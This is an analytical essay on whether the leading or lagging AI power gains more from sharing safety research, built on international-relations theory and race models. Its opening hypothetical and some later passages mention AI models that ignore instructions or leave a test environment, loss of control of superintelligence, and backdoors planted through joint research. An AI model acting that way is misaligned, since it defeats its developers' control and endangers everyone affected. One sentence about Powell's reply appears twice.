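# Whether the leading or the lagging AI power gains more from shared safety research

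## Leaders, laggards and what each can gain

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems less likely to cause disasters. Researchers can publish their findings, trade them or keep them private. This choice is harder when two rival states are both developing advanced AI and one is ahead, because it is unclear which state would gain more from sharing and whether the leader could end up worse off. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, but these questions arise for any two rivals.

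Suppose that developers in the leading state have found a training method that makes their models less likely to violate instructions, such as an instruction to stay inside a test environment. If their government shared the method with the rival state, the rival's models would become safer, which would protect everyone those models could have harmed, including people in the leading state. But if the rival is holding back a powerful model because it often fails to follow instructions, the method would also allow the rival to release that model months earlier.

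Here, the leader is the state whose developers have the more capable AI systems, and the laggard is the state behind it. The lead is the gap between them, measured in capability or in months. Catch-up time is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing. Diffusion is the progress the laggard makes by using knowledge the leader developed first, and it shortens catch-up time. Shared safety research means methods and findings that both states can use to lower the chance of an AI system causing a disaster.

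A safety requirement is a binding safety constraint when it delays the release of a system that is otherwise ready. The rival's unreleased model faces such a constraint, but even a very dangerous model does not if its developers would have released it anyway.

Enmity is how bad a state thinks its rival's victory would be, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster that strikes both states). High values are plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind intolerable. Such officials would be near the top of the scale.

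### Three flows, three channels

Safety research can flow from the leader to the laggard, as in the case above. It can also flow the other way, since researchers in a country that is behind overall can still find something first. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in China, introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. This is only a loose precedent, because the research was on capabilities and the laboratory belonged to an American company. Researchers from both states can also produce something new together, as they already do in universities. According to a count the paper cites, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, though most AI safety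 research comes from Americans without foreign co-authors.

Whether a state gives or receives safety research, sharing can affect it in three ways. It can make the state's own systems safer. It can make the rival's systems safer, which benefits the state if a failure abroad would do damage at home. And it can raise or lower the state's chance of reaching some decisive level of AI before the rival does.

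| Flow | Leader's systems | Laggard's systems | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader to laggard | No change | Safer | Moves towards the laggard if a safety problem was delaying it |
| Laggard to leader | Safer | No change | Moves towards the leader if a safety problem was delaying it |
| New joint research | Safer | Safer | Moves towards whichever state the problem was delaying more |

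The top row is the contentious one. A leader that shares its safety method doesn't make its own systems any safer, because it already had the method. It gains only because the laggard's systems fail less often, and it may lose part of its lead in exchange. The laggard gets safer systems and may also be able to release them sooner.

Two complications reduce what the leader gains from sharing safety research. First, the laggard's developers may respond to safer models by taking more risks with them, running them with fewer checks or giving them more dangerous jobs. This risk compensation would offset some of the safety the leader expected to gain. Second, the lead itself can improve safety. Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work (research on making AI pursue the goals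 its developers intend) at the critical moment. A leader that has given up some of its lead has less of it to use this way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the lead would be used for alignment, since in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. If they are right, a shorter lead reduces the leader's safety less than Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

The act of sharing, however, may do some good apart from the content. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to attacking the leader's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues expect sharing to signal that a state does not want a race. The table omits both effects, and a leader with a long lead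 might value them most because it has the most to fear from a desperate rival.

### When a rival's larger gain stops cooperation

A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is than it would have been without sharing. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than its rival. A leader can gain a lot in absolute terms but still gain less than its rival, and then it has to decide which kind of gain to care about. The comparison matters in practice because the leader controls the method. If its government thinks the laggard would gain more, it may withhold the method even though sharing would leave both states safer.

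Scholars of international relations fought over this problem for years before anyone applied it to AI. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), defended the realist position, on which states live without any authority above them and so have to watch their standing against one another. A state will turn down a deal that benefits it, he argued, if it expects its partner to benefit more. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

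U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is its sensitivity to the difference. With k at zero only the state's own gain counts. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

U is positive as long as W is less than V(1 + 1/k), so the leader should refuse any deal in which the laggard gains more than that. At k = 0.5, the laggard can gain up to three times as much as the leader before the leader should refuse. The limit falls to twice as much at k = 1 and 1.25 times as much at k = 4. Enmity, the loss from a rival's victory, is one reason for a high k, but k applies to any gap in gains, including gaps that don't affect who wins.

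Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's formula is less strict than the verbal rule it was meant to express. In his example, a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gets 35 more. With k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts because the result is positive.

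Lieshout's other objection weakens Grieco's rule more in the AI case. A state has to compare a deal with what will happen without one, and the rule leaves this out. Lieshout imagines a state that could join an alliance against a common enemy. Its ally will profit far more, and the state may hate that, but it joins anyway if the enemy would otherwise destroy it. Without a deal, the AI leader faces a laggard whose models still ignore instructions. If one of those models could cause a disaster that reaches the leader, V is large, and a big W matters less. Lieshout also argued that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs, so a leader far ahead should have a lower k than one whose rival is close behind.

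Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when there are only two states, but showed that this obstacle shrinks quickly under other conditions. When there are several states, two that cooperate can both pull ahead of the rest, so a loss against the partner matters less. The structure of the underlying problem also matters. Concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. If the absolute gains do not have that structure, concern for relative gains has much less effect.

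Most writers describe the AI race as dominated by two states, which is the case Snidal considers hardest for cooperation. But sharing a safety method need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If making the laggard's models safer also protects the leader's people, the leader gains from sharing even if it gets nothing back, provided it values that protection more than any lead it loses.

Snidal's point about numbers may not hold for published safety research, though the support for this doubt is thin. According to a grant description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, a master's dissertation argued that his conclusions fail for public goods when many states take part and care about both absolute and relative gains. Published safety research is close to a public good, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others.

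In his reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, also from 1991, Powell challenged the assumption that some states simply care about relative gains and others do not. He built a model in which that concern follows from the constraints states face, chiefly how much they would lose by using force. Cooperation breaks down when those losses are small enough to make war a real option, because a partner that gains more today can use its advantage to attack tomorrow. The same states can tolerate the same gap if the losses would be too great for war to be an option.

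I find this reply the most useful for AI because it makes k depend on weapons rather than temperament.

For AI this is the most useful of the replies, because it makes k depend on what a lead in AI lets a state do rather than on temperament. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a leak-proof missile defence. On those assumptions, every month of lead is dangerous to the other side. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right, a leader can safely let a nuclear-armed laggard gain more than the leader does.

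In an exchange published as Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other important reasons for states to worry about unequal gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, with or without the assumptions Grieco disputed. The proof does not remove the obstacle to cooperation between only two states, which Snidal had conceded from the start.

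### Two opposite answers

On one view, the laggard gains more because a safety problem keeps it from releasing its best systems, and shared research removes that problem. Bucknall and colleagues come close to making this argument when they list four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety. Joint work can expose sensitive information, and it can let a hostile partner plant a backdoor. Safety research may also advance capabilities everywhere, either because safer systems perform better or because developers can use a safety advance to make a system more suitable for deployment. The fourth risk is that it may help the rival catch up.

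Their example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This improved both safety and performance. The method in the opening case looks similar, since a model that follows instructions is easier to control and to sell.

The first answer follows if safety research makes models fit for deployment and the laggard has a model waiting to be deployed. Bucknall and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They leave the specific benefits of each kind of research for later work, so their paper doesn't establish who gains more on balance. They do rank areas of research by risk, and judge verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre) and shared protocols to be easier to cooperate on than common infrastructure or joint evaluations. Protocols carry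 little risk of advancing a rival because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, a protocol will not make a laggard much safer unless it gets the laggard's developers to do what they had been neglecting.

The opposite view is that the leader gains most, because its rival builds fewer reckless systems. Most of the reasoning comes from Rendall and colleagues, who argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so every state has an incentive to spread solutions to the alignment problem. Collaboration raises the chance that whoever builds one first will know how to control it, which protects a leader that might still lose the race. Rendall and colleagues expect other states to adopt a working solution once one state has shared it. Bucknall and colleagues agree that a leader may share on its own initiative when this serves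 its interests. Both papers cite as a precedent the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

None of this shows that the leader gains *more*. Rendall and colleagues argue that all states benefit, but they do not compare how much each gains. Their premise also depends on the size of the disaster. A superintelligence that escapes control threatens everyone, but a lesser failure might wreck only the laggard's power grid or companies. A leader with high enmity could welcome such a failure, and sharing a method that prevented it would benefit only the laggard.

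The two answers rest on different guesses about what the laggard would do without the method. If it would wait until its model was safe, the method mainly saves it time. The leader then loses some of its lead and gets little protection in return, because the laggard was not going to release the dangerous version. If the laggard would release the model regardless, the method saves it no time, and the leader gets a less dangerous rival while keeping almost all of its lead. Rendall and colleagues seem to have this second laggard in mind when they write that developers who ignore safety can move faster and may arrive first.

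The first answer holds only if safety concerns are delaying the laggard's releases, and the second only if they aren't. A leader that cares a great deal about finishing first therefore has the most reason to refuse to share safety research with a careful laggard. A real laggard may be careful about some defects and careless about others. For example, it may hold back a model that leaks secrets but release one that tends to ignore instructions. Sharing a fix for the leaks would then shrink the leader's lead, while sharing a fix for the disobedience would improve safety.

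## Two simple models and their opposite answers

Two small models show where the disagreement comes from. In both, a state that finishes first without a disaster gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A disaster leaves both states with 0. Most of the examples below set e at 0.5, so if there is no disaster, losing the race is worth half as much as winning it.

The first model and the extension of the second are this reference's own illustrations, with made-up numbers. They can show which state gains more and when a gain turns into a loss, but not how large the gains would be in a real race.

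### An open race with fixed dangers

In the first model either state may finish first, and each state's system has a fixed chance of causing a disaster if its owner wins. Call it the open race. The leader wins with chance w. A disaster follows a leader's win with chance a and a laggard's win with chance b. The leader's payoff is

w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − b)(1 − e)

and the laggard's is

(1 − w)(1 − b) + w(1 − a)(1 − e).

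In each line, the first term is the value of winning without a disaster, and the second is the value of losing to a rival that avoids disaster.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster is 10% if the leader wins and 40% if the laggard wins. Each side values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from winning safely plus 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 from losing safely, or 0.78 in total. The laggard's is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from winning safely plus 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 from losing safely, or 0.48 in total.

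If the leader shares a method that halves the danger of the laggard's system, b falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The leader's payoff rises to 0.80 and the laggard's to 0.52. Both states are better off than without the deal, which is the comparison Lieshout insisted on, but the laggard gains twice as much as the leader.

That ratio doesn't depend on w, a or b. A safer laggard system matters only when the laggard wins, and in that case the laggard receives 1 and the leader receives 1 − e. The laggard's gain is therefore 1/(1 − e) times the leader's. With no enmity (e = 0) the two gain equally, and at e = 0.8 the laggard gains five times as much.

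Under Grieco's formula, from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the leader may still refuse. Since the laggard gains twice as much, the leader refuses if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, is above 1. For other levels of enmity, e, the cutoff for k is (1 − e)/e, which is 4 at e = 0.2 and 0.25 at e = 0.8.

There is a good case for setting k to zero here, though. Enmity already accounts for the leader's loss if the laggard wins, and a positive k counts much the same loss again. Refusing makes sense only if the laggard's larger gain would hurt the leader in some way unrelated to who wins.

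So far, sharing has not changed w, the leader's chance of winning, but w falls if the method also lets the laggard release its system sooner. With b at 0.2, the leader's payoff is 0.4 + 0.5w, which equals the original 0.78 when w is 0.76. In this example, the leader therefore gains from sharing only if its chance of winning falls by less than four percentage points.

The same calculation for a closer race and for a more lopsided one gives the following results.

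| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's gain from sharing | Laggard's gain | Leader loses if its chance falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.94 |

A leader that is almost certain to win gains almost nothing from sharing, because the laggard's system will hardly ever be the one that matters. If sharing lowers the leader's chance of winning by even one percentage point, that gain is gone. The leader in the close race gains nine times as much and can lose up to nine points before it is worse off. In all three rows, the leader ends up worse off if sharing raises the laggard's chance of winning by more than a fifth, for example from 0.45 to above 0.54.

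A leader can lose from a deal that makes a disaster less likely. In the 0.80 row, the overall chance of a disaster is 0.16 before sharing and 0.12 after it. Suppose sharing also cuts w to 0.70. The chance of a disaster is then 0.13, still below 0.16, but the leader's payoff has fallen from 0.78 to 0.75. A disaster would become more likely than before sharing only if w fell below 0.40, by which point the laggard would be the favourite. If sharing would leave w anywhere between 0.40 and 0.76, a self-interested leader refuses the deal even though it would make everyone safer.

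### Racing to the precipice

The second model is older and better known. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes would be very powerful. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

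In the model, only the winning team's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the losing teams' systems do nothing. The paper explains in a footnote that a team that cuts corners and produces a disastrous AI before anyone else counts as having won the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium condition for two states that know each other's capabilities is short enough to derive here, with the lead measured in capability.

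Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the whole lead by being less careful, so its own safety level must be below s − lead. Winning that way is worth just under s − lead, because that is the chance that its system works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore does not undercut the leader as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − lead

which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it goes up to that limit:

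s = min(1, lead/e).

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the payoffs and arrive at the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The leader is certain to win, but its system then causes a disaster 60% of the time. The leader's payoff is 0.40 and the laggard's is 0.20. Although the laggard never wins, it raises the risk of disaster because its readiness to cut corners stops the leader from being more careful.

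### When safety is cheaper for one side

In the original model, every team gives up exactly one unit of speed for each unit of safety, so safety research has nothing to improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax", taken from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for the cost of building an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A safety method can be treated as a cut in that tax.

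Let a unit of safety cost the leader kA in speed and the laggard kB. (These have nothing to do with Grieco's k.) If the leader chooses s, the laggard can overtake only with a safety level below (kA × s − lead)/kB. It stays behind if that is worth no more than s(1 − e), and solving for s gives

s = min(1, lead/(kA − kB(1 − e))).

If the denominator is zero or negative, undercutting is never worthwhile and the leader can be completely safe. When both costs are 1, the formula becomes lead/e again.

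Now suppose a method halves the cost of safety, from 1 to 0.5, for any state that has the method. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, there are four cases.

| Who has the method | Leader's safety level | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leader only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both states | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Laggard only | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

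New joint research moves the two states from the "neither" row to the "both" row. The leader gains 0.40 and the laggard 0.20, so this time the leader gains twice as much. A laggard whose own k is above 1 would turn down this research even though it would double the laggard's payoff.

If the leader hands over a method that only it has, the two states move from "leader only" to "both", and each loses. The leader drops from 1.00 to 0.80 and the laggard from 0.50 to 0.40.

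In this model, receiving a free safety method leaves the laggard worse off. When only the leader has the method and takes full precautions, the laggard could overtake with a safety level of just under 0.3. Staying behind is worth 0.5 to it, so it stays behind. Once the laggard has the method too, it gives up less safety to reach the same speed and could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.6, which is better than staying behind. To deter it, the leader speeds up by cutting its own safety to 0.8. Overtaking and staying behind are then both worth 0.4 to the laggard, down from 0.5. The laggard never uses the method in a system that wins the race, but having it makes its threat to overtake more credible, which leads the leader to build a system that is more dangerous for both of them.

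The laggard would do better to refuse the gift, if it could prove that it had refused.

The result in the "laggard only" row has the same cause. If the laggard discovers a method and keeps it to itself, both states are worse off than if nobody had discovered it. Sharing the method with the leader raises the laggard's payoff from 0.13 to 0.40 and the leader's from 0.27 to 0.80.

Under the formula, a lower kA never makes the leader less safe, and a lower kB never makes it safer. New research that lowers both costs helps if kA falls by more than (1 − e) times the fall in kB. At e = 0.5, a method that lowers kB by 0.5 has to lower kA by more than 0.25. Joint research that suits the laggard's systems much better than the leader's might not meet this condition.

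How much the method matters also depends on the lead. These are the leader's payoffs at e = 0.5.

| Lead in capability | Neither has it | Leader only | Both have it | Gain from joint research | Loss from handing it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
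| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from joint research peaks at a lead of 0.25 and falls to zero at 0.5. Below the peak, the method doubles the leader's safety level, but doubling a very low level adds little. Above it, the method makes the leader completely safe, but a leader that far ahead would have been fairly careful anyway, and at 0.5 it would be completely safe without the method.

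Handing over the method does the most harm when the race is close. At a lead of 0.10, it raises the leader's chance of disaster from zero to 60%. At leads of 0.25 or more, it does no harm but doesn't benefit the leader either.

Much of the damage arises because the states cannot make binding promises. In the "laggard only" row, suppose the leader stood aside and let the laggard win with full precautions. The laggard would get 1 and the leader 0.5, far more than the 0.13 and 0.27 they get by racing. But the leader could then cut its own safety level to just under 0.7, overtake the laggard and expect almost 0.7. Since the laggard knows this, the arrangement fails. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium. In this example the laggard would prefer such an agreement, since it would get 1 instead of the 0.40 it gets by passing on the method,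 but the leader would prefer to receive the method and get 0.80 instead of 0.5.

### The direction of sharing

The same three flows apply to the open race. If the laggard gives the leader a method that halves the danger of the leader's system, a falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the two states develop the method together, a and b both halve. The table shows the change in each state's payoff, with w at 0.8 in the open race, a lead of 0.2 in the Precipice race, and e at 0.5 in both.

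| Flow | Open race: leader | Open race: laggard | Precipice race: leader | Precipice race: laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader to laggard | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Laggard to leader | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| New joint research | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

In both models, when a method flows to the leader, both states gain and the leader gains twice as much. In the open race, the leader's system adds as much to the chance of disaster as the laggard's, even though it is safer, because it will probably win. A 10% danger that arises 80% of the time adds 0.08, as does a 40% danger that arises 20% of the time. This is also why joint research benefits the two states equally in the open race. With a longer lead, it would favour the leader.

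The two models give opposite answers about a safety method that reaches the laggard. In the open race, the laggard sometimes wins, and its system can then destroy everything, so making that system safer protects both states. In the Precipice race with full information, the laggard never wins, so making its system safer protects nobody. The method only changes what the laggard could do if it tried to overtake, which makes the leader less careful.

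The models also differ in whether the leader's carefulness can change. In the open race the dangers are fixed, so the leader is as careful after sharing as before. In the Precipice race the danger depends only on the leader's carefulness, which responds to every change in the laggard's position. A leader deciding whether to share a method has to ask whether the laggard could win, and whether its own developers would cut corners if the laggard became a stronger competitor. If the laggard could win and the leader's developers would stay as careful as before, the open race is the better guide.

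### A losing system that is still dangerous

Neither model allows for a disaster caused by a system that loses the race, which is a big omission. In the "neither" row of the Precipice table, the laggard has a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's, yet the model assigns no danger to the laggard's system.

Jensen and colleagues compared the assumption that every competitor has its own independent chance of causing a disaster with the assumption that only the winner can cause one. In their analysis, the competitors divide computing power between safety and performance, and they ask which competitor an outsider should subsidise to make a disaster less likely.

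When only the winner could cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive competitor was better for safety than subsidising its rival, except in extreme cases where better performance made safety much cheaper. When either competitor could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one was better if the safety-performance tradeoff was weak, because subsidising its rival would have widened the gap and pushed it to cut corners. If the tradeoff was strong enough, subsidising the more productive competitor was better.

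These results support the view that the choice of assumption matters, but they don't settle who gains from sharing. The subsidy is computing power, which a competitor can also use to go faster, and the paper compares levels of safety rather than each side's gains. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at a finite set of test values, so they call the claims robust observations rather than mathematical results.

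The open race is easy to change in the same way. Let either system cause a disaster, whether or not its owner wins. The chance of avoiding one is then (1 − a)(1 − b), and the leader's payoff becomes

(1 − a)(1 − b)(w + (1 − w)(1 − e)).

With the original numbers, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.2 now raises the leader's payoff from 0.486 to 0.648, a gain of 0.162, and the laggard's from 0.324 to 0.432, a gain of 0.108. The leader now gains more than the laggard, reversing the earlier result, and its gain is eight times what it was when only a winning system could do harm. The leader would still break even if sharing cut its chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.35.

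Sharing is now also worthwhile for a leader with a long lead. At w = 0.95 the leader gains about 0.18, up from 0.005, because a leader that is nearly sure to win has the most to lose if someone else's system causes a disaster first.

The answer depends largely on how capable a system must be before it can cause a disaster that reaches both states. If only the most advanced system in the world could do it, the original open-race model is roughly right, and a leader well ahead has little reason to share. If a system some months behind could do it too, the leader may gain more than the laggard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the second case with competing AI companies, where a catastrophe at any company's frontier destroys what all of them stood to win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the danger depend only on the more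 advanced of two companies and on how far its capabilities have run ahead of safety, so a laggard adds nothing to the danger until it catches up.

Even the changed version of the open race treats a disaster as equally bad for both states. Bova and colleagues note that Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption. They suggest that the model could also cover a disaster short of extinction, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure, but only if every competitor suffered equally, perhaps because the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. If a failure of the laggard's system hurt mainly the laggard, the leader would gain less from making that system safer.

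### Behaviour, enmity and time

The open race model leaves out risk compensation because its dangers are fixed. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a case in which every developer gets a breakthrough that makes many systems safer at little cost, yet it is still unclear whether the systems they build will be safer.

The Precipice calculation keeps enmity at 0.5 whoever has the method, but Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity. If handing over the method lowered enmity even slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader could stay completely safe at a lead of 0.2. Its payoff would remain 1.00, and the laggard's would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 instead of falling to 0.40.

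A promise to share the winnings could have the same effect. Under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, the winner gives part of its prize to good causes, which makes losing less bad. In their formula, a pledge of one fifth would lower enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 if both states valued those causes as much as winning. Real states would probably value them less and so need a larger pledge.

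Sharing can also reveal how far ahead a state is, which often raises the risk of disaster in the Precipice model. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is about 0.33 if each team knows only its own capability, and about 0.42 if both teams know both capabilities. The order of the last two can change when enmity is low and capability matters little, but knowing nothing is never worse than either. Researchers who work closely with a rival's laboratory will learn something about its capabilities. The tables above leave out this added risk because they assume that both states already know both capabilities.

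Neither model includes time: each state chooses once, or not at all, and then someone wins. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up and lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so it matters when the knowledge is shared. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period of rapid progress, so knowledge helps far more if it arrives before those months than after them. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements.

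Speed may matter more than safety spending in that scenario. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common rule on how fast they develop AI would lower it to about 4%. If states behave like Gan's companies, how fast the laggard develops AI after receiving a safety method could matter more than the method itself.

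In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any moment, while a single safety threshold rises steadily for both. They say the threshold could represent the state of alignment research, among other things, in which case any advance benefits both companies at once. Faster progress on safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but when danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even very fast progress doesn't rule out an all-out race. Reducing the danger at any given distance above the threshold makes racing more attractive. Two safety methods that look equally useful in a laboratory could therefore have opposite effects. A method that lets developers safely handle more capable systems would encourage restraint, while one that only makes it less dangerous to exceed that limit would encourage racing.

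## How the gap and the hostility between rivals change the risk

A state with a dangerous new system can deploy it at once or wait until its researchers understand it better, knowing that its rival may finish first. Neither the open race nor the Precipice race includes that choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models it and examines how the danger depends on the gap and the hostility between the rivals. It is a working paper, and the November 2022 draft is marked "preliminary".

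### A race in which states can wait

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see its rival's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can wait or deploy a level 1 or level 2 version. At the end of each period, both states have the same chance of moving up a level.

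Deploying the most capable version a state can build carries the full implementation risk, which is the chance that the attempt causes a disaster. A version one level below the state's knowledge carries the smaller partial implementation risk, because the state understands it better. An attempt may also fail without harm, though more capable versions fail less often. If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version goes first, or a coin toss decides if the two are equally capable. The other state deploys only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

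Level 3 stands for full mastery. A state that reaches it can no longer cause a disaster, and the race ends with a safe victory. Waiting brings this ending closer, but the laggard knows the leader will probably reach level 3 first.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 in a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff gives 1, 1 − e and 0, the scale used in the two simple models and below.

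The model sometimes has more than one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest chance of disaster. Real rivals might settle on a more dangerous one, so the risk could be higher than these results suggest.

### When a safety improvement raises the risk

In the paper's low-enmity example (e = 0.3), the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The partial implementation risk is 5%, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. An attempt fails harmlessly 50% of the time at level 1 and 5% of the time at level 2.

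If the full implementation risk is below about 17%, both states deploy the most capable version they can at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back and the leader deploys only its safer version. Above about 20%, the leader holds back too. Solving the model at one point in each range gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

| Full implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance of disaster |
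|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the safer version | 4% |

The leader switches to waiting because letting the laggard catch up is less harmful to it at 22%, when both states would still be cautious if they drew level. The switch isn't due to a change in the leader's safer version, which is no more dangerous at 22% than at 18%.

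Now suppose the two states jointly develop a safety method that cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 16%, but the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 4% to 17% because both states now deploy versions they had been holding back. Even if a better method made full deployment as safe as partial deployment, at 5%, the chance of disaster would be about 5%, still slightly above the original 4%.

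This is an extreme form of risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which a decision-maker takes more risk because somebody else bears the harm. Here the same states bear the harm as before, and they take more risk only because each attempt is now less likely to cause it.

A reversal like this is less likely when enmity is high. At e = 0.6, losing is so bad that both states already deploy fully at a risk of 22%. The laggard starts to hold back only at a risk of just over 30%, and once the two states have drawn level, both become cautious only above about 34%. The same joint method therefore changes neither state's behaviour, and the chance of disaster falls from 24% to 17%.

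The paper measures total risk, not each state's gain, but its equations also give the expected payoffs. These are the effects of cutting the full implementation risk from 22% to 16%.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster | Change in leader's payoff | Change in laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% → 17% | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | 24% → 17% | +0.06 | +0.03 |

In the milder rivalry, both states lose, and the laggard loses almost twice as much as the leader. In the more hostile one, both gain, and the leader gains about twice as much as the laggard. The leader usually goes first, so most of the benefit comes from its own system becoming safer, and the leader gets the whole prize when that system works.

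These figures apply to joint or published research, since the model gives both states the same full implementation risk. They don't cover cases where a leader hands over a method it already uses.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade those powers to go ahead while a lot of danger remains. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the riskier one.

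### Developers at their performance limit

A related model by Trager, Bova and three co-authors, including Stafford and Dafoe, suggests that a safety improvement rarely backfires completely. GovAI lists the web app based on the model under December 2022. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve. The developer can then keep the same performance and gain the extra safety, or build a more capable system and give up some of that safety.

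Competition pushes developers towards the more capable system, and this can use up the whole benefit of the safety breakthrough. But performance has a limit, called the performance boundary in the model, beyond which more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Developers who don't care much about safety may already be at this limit, in which case a safety improvement makes their systems safer because they can't turn it into more performance.

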